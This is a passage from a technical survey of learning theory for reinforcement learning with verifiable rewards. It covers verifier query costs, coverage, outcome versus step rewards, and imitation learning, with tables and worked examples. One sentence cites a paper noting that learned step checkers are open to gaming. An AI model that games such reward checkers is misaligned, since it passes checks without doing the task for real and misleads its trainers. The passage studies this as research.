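$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(m+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

verifier queries. The two costs inside the brackets add instead of multiplying because the long searches become rare. Over the whole run the current model fails on only about $1/\gamma^2$ prompts, and only those failures set off a search. Every other prompt costs one query.

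The table works this out for $\gamma=0.1$ and a target error of 5%.

| Method | Prompts | Queries if the likelihood quantile is 0.01 | Queries if it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,000, each with a demonstration | none | none |
| RLVR, one rollout per prompt | one per query | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| RLVR, best-of-$m$ | 2,000 | 12,000 | 100 million |

RLVR can therefore work with about as many prompts as SFT needs demonstrations. The difference is entirely in the number of verifier queries and the rollouts they check, which can grow as $k^N$ when the starting model does no better than random guessing on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

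Better algorithms can't remove this requirement in general. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct starting models and tasks on which any learner allowed repeated queries per prompt needs at least about $1/(\gamma^2\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon))$ queries. They prove a similar limit for learners allowed only one query per prompt, so both RLVR rows are close to the best possible.

Building the starting model from a modest number of demonstrations doesn't help either, in the worst case. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ of them, any training method can leave a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts on which the correct response is no more likely than under uniform guessing. With many more than that, SFT alone reaches error $\varepsilon$. The mistakes that remain after SFT may then all be on prompts where finding the correct response would take too many checks for RLVR to be practical.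 The paper calls this the base model barrier.

### Six steps with ten options each

A better starting model needs fewer checks to find a correct response. Suppose a response takes six steps, each with ten options, and only one sequence passes. A model that guesses uniformly at random needs $10^6$ tries on average. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, given that the earlier steps are right, succeeds with probability $0.8^6\approx0.26$ and needs about four tries on average.

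| Accuracy per step | Average tries per pass, six steps | Average tries per pass, sixty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 1,000,000 | $10^{60}$ |
| 50% | 64 | about $10^{18}$ |
| 80% | 4 | 650,000 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 22 |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time needs about four tries per pass on a six-step problem, so nearly every GRPO group of eight provides a training signal. On a sixty-step problem, it needs roughly a million tries per pass. Almost no group then provides a signal, and RLVR takes far more compute.

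One bad step can also undo a good model. If the model is 80% accurate on five steps but guesses on the sixth, it needs about 30 tries. If it is confidently wrong on that step and gives the right option a probability of one in ten thousand, it needs about 30,000. A single demonstration of the step would show what those tries are searching for. (So would a verifier that marked every step: the same paper proves that this replaces $k^N$ with $Nk$, which here is 60.)

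The uniform half of the mixture in best-of-$m$ exploration guards against confident errors by keeping the search from taking much more than $2k^N$ tries. That protection is useful with six steps and ten options. For a real language model, however, sampling tokens uniformly produces gibberish, and practical trainers rely entirely on the model's own samples.

### A measurement on real problems

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for the barrier in Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and in Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained model it came from. They sampled 64 responses from each model to every problem in MATH500 and used the share that were correct as the likelihood. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile at larger values of $\varepsilon$, but both models' quantiles were zero below a certain $\varepsilon$. They conclude that post-training could not extend the model beyond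 problems the base model already had a reasonable chance of solving.

The measurement doesn't fully support that reading. Sixty-four samples cannot distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one, because a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The sampling settings also cut off unlikely tokens, which can reduce a small chance of success to zero. The Qwen team trained the released 8-billion-parameter model largely by distillation from bigger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. Experiments that measure pass@k, which is how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, address the question more directly.

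A synthetic experiment in the same paper fits the theory closely. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and responses were 128 tokens long with 32 options per token. After supervised training, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four of the clusters. Policy gradient on outcome rewards then ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step. It raised the probability of correct responses on clusters where that probability started higher, but made no progress on those four. The task's structure favoured this outcome because the cluster centres were perpendicular vectors, so what the model learned about one cluster's prompts carried over very little to another's.

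### Why a lower SFT loss can leave a worse starting point

The likelihood quantile is one way of describing coverage, the probability that a starting model already gives to correct responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what kind of training produces good coverage. They define a coverage profile, which for a data distribution $\pi_D$, a trained model $\hat\pi$ and a number of attempts $M$ is

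$$\text{Cov}_M=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge M\right].$$

This is the share of the data's responses to which the model gives a probability at least $M$ times too low, so lower values are better. When each prompt has one correct response, it is the share of prompts on which the model would need about $M$ or more tries. The likelihood quantile is the inverse of this curve, giving the number of tries for a given share of prompts.

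Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$M$ sampling to succeed, where the model answers $M$ times and a verifier picks a correct response. For reinforcement learning, they cite evidence that success with many samples predicts success after RLVR, but say that the role of coverage in methods like GRPO is less well understood theoretically.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of SFT progress, can be misleading about coverage. It tracks the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the data's probability for a response and the model's. Coverage depends on how often that ratio is large, not on how large it gets. If a response never appears among $n$ training examples, the model may give it probability zero, which makes the average infinite. But responses that rare make up only around $1/n$ of the data, so missing them barely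 reduces coverage.

The same contrast appears with longer responses. For frozen-feature models, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length, while the bound on coverage grows only logarithmically with length in families with few parameters. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the divergence at the end of training rose linearly with length, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, the divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse. A trainer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore start RLVR from a worse model than an earlier checkpoint. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament aimed at coverage, and in their experiment it selected models that did better when given many attempts.

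Extra attempts make up for missing training data only slowly. One part of the bound on $\text{Cov}_M$ shrinks as $1/\log M$, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 halves it. Another part, which accounts for responses that never appeared in the training data, barely shrinks for simple model families. This is the same difficulty as the base model barrier, analyzed in terms of pretraining. Both analyses assume that some model in the family fits the data exactly, and Chen and colleagues also assume that the data contains successful responses to the task.

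### Many rollouts, few checks

So far each rollout has led to one verifier query. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two costs and find that coverage limits only one of them. They measure coverage as the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives to a response and the probability the starting model gives it,

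$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The best policy here is the one that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Any algorithm in this framework must draw at least about $C$ samples, up to a ceiling set by the penalty, unless it checks a sizeable share of all possible responses. The hard case has a single hidden response that the starting model rarely produces. But the number of reward queries can stay polynomial in the number of features $d$, however poor the coverage.

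Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the starting model. It queries the reward for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that the pairs already checked don't cover. With $d$ features, the number of new directions is limited, so further sampling doesn't keep adding queries. The algorithm then fits a reward model to the results and uses it to choose among fresh samples.

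This result and the exponential lower bound on queries can both hold because the two papers make different assumptions about how much one can learn from a failed response. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of known features of the whole response, so checking one response gives information about every response that resembles it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's verifier tests for an exact match, so a fail rules out one sequence among $k^N$ and gives almost no information about the others.

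Where the assumption holds, reducing the number of checks matters most when each check takes a lot of compute, as with proof checkers and long test suites. It helps little in ordinary math training, where generating a rollout takes far more compute than checking its answer by comparing two numbers. The method also requires extra compute after training, because the final policy draws samples from the starting model and rejects most of them, so each answer can take about $C$ samples.

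### Spending effort where the model still fails

Best-of-$m$ exploration saves queries by searching only after a failure. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of prompts. Its methods, called automatic curriculum or autocurriculum, choose which problems to train on based on the model's own results.

The procedure adapts boosting, a classical way of combining weak classifiers into a strong one. It trains a model to modest accuracy, uses the verifier to find prompts on which the models trained so far tend to fail, and trains the next model mainly on those. The final answer is the one most models give. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

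For RLVR, suppose the starting model gives the correct chain of reasoning a probability of at least $1/C$ on every prompt, and let $d$ measure the complexity of the model family. Sampling until something passes on every prompt takes about $dC/\varepsilon$ rollouts. The curriculum reduces this to about

$$dC+\frac d\varepsilon.$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $C=100$ and a 1% error target, that is 200,000 rollouts instead of 10 million. Only about $d$ prompts per round need searches that take many rollouts, and the remaining rollouts are used to test the models trained so far. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are not small. The theorem requires more than seventy rounds at that error target.

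The curriculum also helps SFT. The trainer asks a teacher for demonstrations only on prompts where the verifier shows that the current models do poorly. This reduces the number of demonstrations from about $d/\varepsilon$ to about $d$, or from 100,000 to 1,000 in the same example, although the trainer still needs $d/\varepsilon$ prompts and checks. The reduction holds only if the final answer is all that matters. If the whole chain of reasoning has to match the teacher's, the trainer again needs about $d/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, because the verifier gives no information about intermediate tokens.

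The strongest versions of these theorems assume deterministic models, a single correct final answer per prompt and a verifier that never errs. For models that sample their answers, the SFT guarantee weakens to at least 60% accuracy on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Voting over repeated samples can restore high accuracy when answers are unique. The RLVR method also abandons any prompt the starting model doesn't cover. Rajaraman and colleagues see a rough form of the same principle in DAPO, a training system that drops prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail.

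### How far the exponential cost carries over

The assumption of a single correct response is the least realistic, since most real problems have many acceptable solutions. If 1,000 of the million six-step sequences were acceptable, the uniform guesser would need 1,000 tries instead of a million. For a real model, the relevant $\alpha$ is the total probability of all responses that pass, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu treat it this way when they measure Qwen. Similarly, the exponent should count only the decisions that affect correctness, which may be far fewer than the tokens. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in one of their bounds, replacing the length of the response with a measure of how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text.

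The lower bounds are also worst-case results, which guarantee that some task is exponentially hard but don't estimate how common such tasks are. The number of checks needed depends heavily on whether training on one prompt helps with others. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled a model's MATH500 score by training on a single problem, so the improvement carried over to hundreds of others. But the model could already solve many of those some of the time, so the result is weak evidence about prompts with almost no chance of a pass.

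Frozen features restrict this kind of transfer further. Full RLVR changes the internal representations as well as the last layer, so it might connect a hard problem to easier ones in a way that fixed features can't. Neither the upper nor the lower bounds cover full RLVR, and changing the representations could help or hurt, since it can also damage abilities the model already had.

There is one setting in which theory does show progress from easy problems to hard ones. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study tasks that apply the same unknown rule at every step to update a state, such as keeping a running total modulo some number. The starting model has a reasonable chance on short blocks of $B$ steps but almost none on the full length $T$. The trainer splits long problems into blocks, uses the verifier to train on those, and chains the results.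 Errors accumulate along the chain, so the block models have to be very accurate. With ten blocks, an average error of 2.5% per block guarantees only that the whole chain is right at least three quarters of the time. Boosting supplies the extra accuracy, and the number of verifier queries comes to about

$$\frac d\varepsilon+\frac TB\,d\,C_{\text{ans}}+d\,C_{\text{seq}}.$$

Here $1/C_{\text{ans}}$ is the starting model's minimum chance of getting a block's final state right, and $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ is its minimum chance of getting every state in the block right. A model with 80% accuracy per step needs about 650,000 tries to solve a sixty-step problem as a single block. If the problem is split into blocks of six steps, $C_{\text{ans}}$ and $C_{\text{seq}}$ are each at most about four, and the terms that depend on coverage come to roughly $40d$.

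The number of checks no longer grows exponentially with the full length. However, this result requires a verifier that accepts problems of any length up to $T$, so that the trainer can check a guess about the state at any intermediate step as well as the final answer. This is easy to arrange for a running total, but for a mathematical proof or a large program, somebody would first have to find intermediate results that a checker can mark.

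## Does checking only the final answer cost more than checking every step?

An outcome reward scores only the finished response, while a process reward scores each step or token. Two theorems appear to conflict on how much harder it is to learn from outcome rewards than from process rewards. One shows that it is no harder, apart from factors that grow modestly with the number of steps. The other shows that it can be exponentially harder. The theorems make different assumptions about what the learner already has, and language models don't fit the first theorem's assumptions well.

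### Finding a response one step at a time

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the exponential gap in the same simplified model as before, with $k$ options for each of a response's $N$ tokens. Their process verifier can check unfinished text, and returns 1 if the text so far matches the beginning of the correct response and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm samples a whole response from the current model and checks it. If the response fails, the algorithm builds a new one from the start, trying tokens at each position until one passes, then moving to the next.

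In the worst case, the search takes on the order of $Nk$ checks instead of $k^N$. The table also gives the number of checks when the verifier marks only some of the steps, for a model that guesses uniformly in the earlier six-step example.

| Where the verifier can mark | Average checks, six steps with ten options |
|---|---|
| After every step | 60 |
| After every second step | 300 |
| After every third step | 2,000 |
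| Only at the end | 1,000,000 |

The demands on the starting model also fall. With outcome rewards, the cost depends on the probability of the whole correct response. With process rewards, it depends on the least likely token in that response, given that the earlier tokens are right. Call that token's probability $\alpha$, after setting aside the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of verifier queries is then

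$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(N\min\big(\tfrac1\alpha,\,k\big)+\frac1\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is again the margin by which the ideal weights favour the correct token. A model that gets each of sixty steps right 80% of the time needs about 75 checks to build a correct response, compared with 650,000 tries when only the end is marked.

In the synthetic experiment where training with outcome rewards made no progress on four clusters of prompts, process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response on those clusters. The overall test error also kept falling with process rewards, whereas it levelled off with outcome rewards.

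### A supervised start plus step rewards

A corollary in the same paper covers combining SFT with step rewards. With a fixed learning rate, the number of demonstrations SFT alone needs grows with $N$, and the number of queries step rewards alone need grows with $Nk$. Running a short SFT stage first removes the factor of $N$ from the demonstrations and the factor of $k$ from the queries. The table shows the resulting counts, calculated for the size of the paper's synthetic task (128 tokens with 32 options each), with $\gamma=0.1$ and a target error of 5%.

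| Training | Demonstrations | Verifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed learning rate | 256,000 | none |
| Step rewards only | none | about 410,000 |
| SFT with a fixed rate, then step rewards | 2,000 | about 15,000 |
| SFT, adaptive learning rate | 2,000 | none |

In the last row, SFT with an adaptive learning rate reaches the same error with the same 2,000 demonstrations and no verifier, which weakens the result. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge this and leave beating well-tuned SFT to future work. The corollary also needs an extra assumption about the model's features. The result is better evidence that step rewards can make up for a poorly tuned SFT stage than that combining SFT with step rewards is the best use of 2,000 demonstrations.

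### Recovering step rewards from totals

The optimistic theorem comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Their learner doesn't search for anything. It receives a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, each labelled only with its total reward. The theorem assumes that this total is the sum of $H$ hidden step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. The method has three parts:

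1. On half of the data, fit a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible.
2. Use the fitted function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half.
3. Run any algorithm designed for step rewards.

The fitted function can misjudge the value of a new policy by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The number $C$ measures coverage step by step. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there, and how often the policy that generated the data does so.

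Coverage of single steps can be far better than coverage of whole trajectories. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two actions each, the state records only the step number, and coin flips determined the actions in the data. If a policy makes a fixed choice at each step, each action it chooses is twice as likely under the policy as in the data, so $C=2$. Its whole sequence of actions is about a million times as likely. Earlier analyses of learning from totals relied on this whole-sequence ratio. The new bound uses $C$ instead, and doubling the number of steps at the same $C$ multiplies the required data by eight.

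It is not obvious that $C$ should be enough, because a fit to totals can be right for the wrong reasons. The function might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate another by 0.3, so that the errors cancel in the data but not under a policy that takes only the overrated step. The proof rules this out with what Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Consider all the trajectories that pass through a state $s$. Given $s$, what happens afterwards is independent of how the trajectory got there, so the variances add:

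$$\text{Var}(\text{total error}\mid s)=\text{Var}(\text{error before } s\mid s)+\text{Var}(\text{error after } s\mid s).$$

If the error before $s$ varied a lot, later errors could not consistently cancel it, and the total error would vary too. So if the model fits the totals well, the error up to each commonly visited state must be nearly constant. If a later error cancels this constant error, it does so for every policy that passes through that state. States where the errors vary widely must be rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most $C$ times as often. Chaining this argument through the $H$ steps adds a factor of about $H^3$ to the squared error, not an exponential one.

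### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the price of the missing step rewards more exactly. When the goal is still a sum, their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy using about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They also prove that some tasks need $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ even when $C$ is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so labelling only the totals costs one extra factor of $H$ if algorithms with step rewards can reach that bound. (Totals here run up to $H$, whereas Jia and colleagues scale them to at most 1, so the exponents in the two papers are not directly comparable.)

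If the reward is instead a product, so that a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, any learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with $C$ at most 2 and no randomness in the environment. To come within 1/8 of the best policy on average, a learner may need at least 262,144 trajectories for twenty steps and about 275 billion for forty.

The twenty coin flips show why. If the total is a sum, each right choice raises it a little, so averaging over many trajectories shows which choices are right. If the total is a product, a trajectory scores 0 whether it has nineteen right choices or none, and only about one random trajectory in a million scores 1. However, Ren and Xie find polynomial bounds for other ways of combining step rewards, provided that different step rewards lead to noticeably different outcomes.

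When only the final answer of a multi-step solution is checked, the chance of passing is usually closer to the product of the steps' success rates. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, averages 99 correct steps but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time.

### Are the good responses already in the data?

A verifier's mark on a language model's response can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the last step's reward is the mark, and every other step's reward is zero. The theorem by Jia and colleagues then applies, but only one path leads to each state, so, as they note, covering the last step amounts to covering the whole response. If the state is something shorter, such as the step number, coverage may be good, but the mark is no longer a sum of step rewards. In both cases, the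 amount of data needed can again grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The optimistic theorem is still useful when the data already contain good responses at a reasonable rate. Outcome marks can then identify what makes those responses good, and marking every step gives only a polynomial saving. If the data contain no good responses, the learner has to find them, and step marks can make an exponentially long search short. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu contrast their result with that of Jia and colleagues in the same way. They call their barrier computational rather than statistical, because even a learner with a perfect model of the outcome reward might have to submit exponentially many candidates to it.

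Outcome rewards aren't always much worse when the learner has to explore, though. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own trajectories. Its algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, leaving out a factor for the complexity of the function class, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset would have. This is within about a factor of $H$ of the number needed by a standard algorithm that sees the reward for every step. The learner has to fit rewards and plan its exploration together, because fitting the rewards first can trap it in regions that provide no new information.

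The same paper constructs tasks with only two steps on which learning from outcome rewards takes a number of trajectories exponential in $d$, the number of features, while learning from step rewards takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Outcome rewards can therefore be hard to learn from even when responses are short. In these tasks, the step rewards have a structure that makes them easy to learn, and summing them into a single outcome reward removes that structure.

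Emadi adds a limit on how far back an outcome can provide information about a step. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, leaving at most a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining signal. With 10,000 samples, $\eta=0.85$ and a signal strength of 0.2, outcomes can identify good steps up to about 47 steps from the end. Ten times as many samples would extend this by only about 14 steps. Extra rollouts help less if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of rollouts provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

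Emadi recommends checking at intervals instead of at every step, with the checks evenly spaced if the signal fades at a constant rate. But Emadi assumes a fixed policy. As training makes the later steps more reliable, a failure at the end should become better evidence of an early mistake.

### Estimating step marks with extra rollouts

A trainer can mark steps without human labels by stopping a response after any step, having a model finish it several times and counting how many completions pass. The change in pass rate from one step to the next is the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as process rewards, because a policy that maximises their sum also maximises the original reward.

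For the sail problem, suppose the pass rate is 25% at the start, 40% once the response has the right constant and 70% once it reaches $V^3=2048$. A response that then takes the cube root correctly has step advantages of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30. One that gets the cube root wrong has 0.15, 0.30 and −0.70, so its correct algebra still earns credit. Each response's advantages sum to its final mark (1 or 0) minus the starting pass rate, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. The step rewards redistribute the outcome reward within the response without changing which responses are best.

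Using pass rates as rewards doesn't work in general. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the policy that maximises the sum of pass rates falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a third of the full reward range. One problem is that a response can collect 0.4 for every idle step it adds while its pass rate stays at 40%, even though each idle step has zero advantage. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless something constrains the whole response.

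Estimating these advantages takes many completions. Estimating the difference between two pass rates near 50% with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 completions at each point, or roughly 2,000 for a ten-step response. If no completion ever passes, every estimate is zero, and the trainer still faces the original search problem. The theorem allows a stronger model to write the completions, which could help if the trainer has one.

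### What human step labels achieved

The best-known experiment in favour of step marks is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A fixed model based on GPT-4, which was not trained on the step marks, generated many solutions to each competition problem, and a separately trained reward model picked one. The team compared a reward model trained on outcomes with one trained on human step marks. The step-trained model scored each solution by the probability that all its steps were correct. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, now known as MATH500. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

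The two large reward models had different training sets, so the team ran a cleaner comparison by training small ones on the same solutions, with either step labels or outcome labels. The large step-trained model supplied both kinds of label in place of human labellers. The small models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also beat final-answer checks, so part of the advantage of step labels over those checks came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the checks mark as correct.

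Labellers stopped at the first mistake, so the only information their labels added to an accurate outcome label was where the first error occurred in a wrong solution. Even so, the project collected nearly 1.1 million step labels to get about 800,000 usable ones on 75,000 solutions. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions before joining the main phase. In the small-scale tests, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

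Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar final accuracy with both kinds of label on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to scale, since in their data a few step labels also performed about as well as many outcome labels. Neither result contradicts the theorem by Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial savings from step labels and doesn't claim that ordinary training methods make the best use of outcome labels.

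### Step checkers trained on outcomes

Later work tried to avoid the human labels, usually by marking a step as good if completions from it reach the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes a great many rollouts. They add that a model can recover from a wrong step, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the step was correct.

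Their alternative, TIPS, trains a model to judge finished solutions. The model writes out its reasoning, marks each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is trained with GRPO and rewarded only for that prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so training on outcomes should also improve the step marks. The table shows results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

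| Step checker | Source of labels | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Lightman and colleagues' data | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd method | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN method | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
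| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

The older checkers started from weaker models, so comparing the four versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking shows the effect of the labels more clearly than comparing everything in the table. Even these four differ in more than the source of their labels. TIPS lets the model reason in writing before it marks a step, while SCAN trains it to output a score directly, and the untrained model already beats SCAN. Two other methods that used outcome labels to train models to output scores directly did even worse, reaching 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 labels.

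Fan and colleagues also show when the approach should fail. The written reasoning is guaranteed to contain information about the steps only if the outcome is hard to guess without that reasoning, the trained model predicts outcomes accurately, and the outcome depends largely on whether the steps are correct. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns, the outcome depends less closely on the steps, and TIPS improved the two 4-billion-parameter models by only 2.5 and 5.4 points.

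TIPS learns from existing solutions, some right and some wrong, and in theory outcome labels should be very useful in this setting. Using such a checker to train another model adds a risk. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned step checkers can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to gaming, and looks for ways to add their scores to GRPO while keeping the reliability of the final-answer check.

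## When can pass-fail feedback teach what imitation cannot?

A demonstration is an especially strong label when each prompt has exactly one correct response, as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume, because copying it is the only way to be right. When many responses would pass, a demonstration shows only one of them, but a verifier can grade any response the model produces. Several theorems use this difference to construct cases where imitation fails. In some of these cases, though, the demonstrations contain all the information a learner needs, and imitation fails because of how training uses them.

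### Two hundred possible answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail even when there are only two candidate rules for what counts as correct. In one case that fits their theorem, a single prompt has 200 possible answers. Rule A, the true rule, accepts 101 of them and rule B accepts 100, with exactly one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer.

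Suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks at random from all the correct answers. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/101 under rule A and 1/100 under rule B. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore selects B, and a model that answers at random from B's list is right only 1% of the time. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because each one multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of B over A by 1.01. A verifier would expose the error almost at once, because a random answer from B's list fails 99% of the time and a single failure is enough to rule B out.

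The learner goes wrong here because its assumption about the demonstrator is false. If the demonstrator's policy does belong to a known list $\Pi$ and its answers are always correct, maximum likelihood works well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of maximum likelihood after $m$ demonstrations is at most $6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$.

If we drop the assumption and allow every policy that gives only correct answers, the list of policies becomes infinite and a different problem arises. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, the true rule accepts only 0, and the other candidate rule accepts both. Every demonstration is a 0, which fits either rule. A policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on all others has the same likelihood as one that always answers 0, so some maximum-likelihood policies are wrong on almost every new prompt. A neural network trained only on zeros would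 probably still answer 0 on new prompts. The theorem shows only that likelihood doesn't rule out the bad policy, not that SFT would find it.

### The same demonstrations, used differently

Joshi and colleagues also give a learner that succeeds in both examples without any pass-fail marks. It works with the candidate rules directly and makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers:

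1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. On each prompt, give the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstration and discard every rule that rejects it. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

In the 200-answer example, the shared answer has weight 2 and every other answer has weight 1, so the learner is right from the start. In general, the number of mistakes it makes is at most $\log_2$ of the number of rules.

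The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration does, so doubling never adds more weight than discarding removes. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, the number of rules. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it weighs $2^M$, which can't exceed the total. The doubling is essential, because a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make nearly half as many mistakes as there are rules.

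Correct demonstrations are therefore enough to learn from in this setting, and the failure comes from maximum likelihood. But the alternative method isn't a practical substitute for RLVR. It needs a separate weight for every candidate rule, and there are far too many candidates to list if the rules are neural networks with billions of parameters. The true rule must also be among the candidates, whereas a verifier applies the true rule without the learner having to model it.

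When a demonstrator is sometimes wrong, a learner may need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, instead of $1/\varepsilon$, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's accuracy. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ are enough if the trained model can give two or more answers to each prompt and gets credit for the best one.

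Their example has one prompt and two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the right answer appears 52% of the time, and a learner that can give only one answer needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to work out which is more common. If the learner can give both answers, it doesn't need to work this out. The right answer must still be picked from the pair, which a verifier could do with one check. Going beyond two answers helps much less. With $N$ candidate rules, allowing $k$ answers reduces a $\log N$ term in the number of demonstrations to $\log N/\log k$.

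### Mistakes an expert never makes

A model that imitates an expert is also trained only on the situations that the expert gets into. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a checker that accepts or rejects each step a text generator proposes. After a rejection, the generator tries again. As with step rewards, an accurate checker can make an exponentially long search short.

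Behaviour cloning trains the checker to imitate the recorded decisions of an expert checker working with the generator. The alternative is interactive training, where the checker makes its own decisions and an expert corrects its mistakes.

Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that enters a failure mode whenever the checker rejects a correct step. In this mode, it often proposes one particular faulty step that it hardly ever proposes otherwise. An expert never rejects a correct step, so recordings of an expert never show the failure mode. A checker trained on them will sometimes reject a correct step, and it then has no way to recognise the faulty step that often follows.

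Suppose that training uses $m$ recordings and that the family of possible checkers has VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of its complexity. A behaviour-cloned checker must either reject correct steps at a rate that does not shrink as $m$ grows, or let through faulty ones at a rate of about $d/m$. Interactive training lets through faulty steps at a rate of about $1/m$ and rejects correct ones at about $d/m$. With $d=100$ and $m=10{,}000$, the $d/m$ rate for faulty steps under behaviour cloning is 1%, compared with 0.01% under interactive training, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

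Interactive training here shifts the errors towards wrong rejections, which do less harm because the generator can try again, but it doesn't lower the total error rate. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work in which behaviour cloning matched interactive methods on total error, under suitable assumptions.

The interactive learner also gets more than a pass-fail mark, because the expert points out the first faulty step. The theorem therefore supports training on a model's own attempts, but it doesn't support one-bit rewards. Demonstrations can sometimes supply the labels. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the dataset contains all of them, a partial solution is correct exactly when one of those solutions begins with it. The learner can then check its own attempts against the dataset without an expert.

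### Rare long solutions

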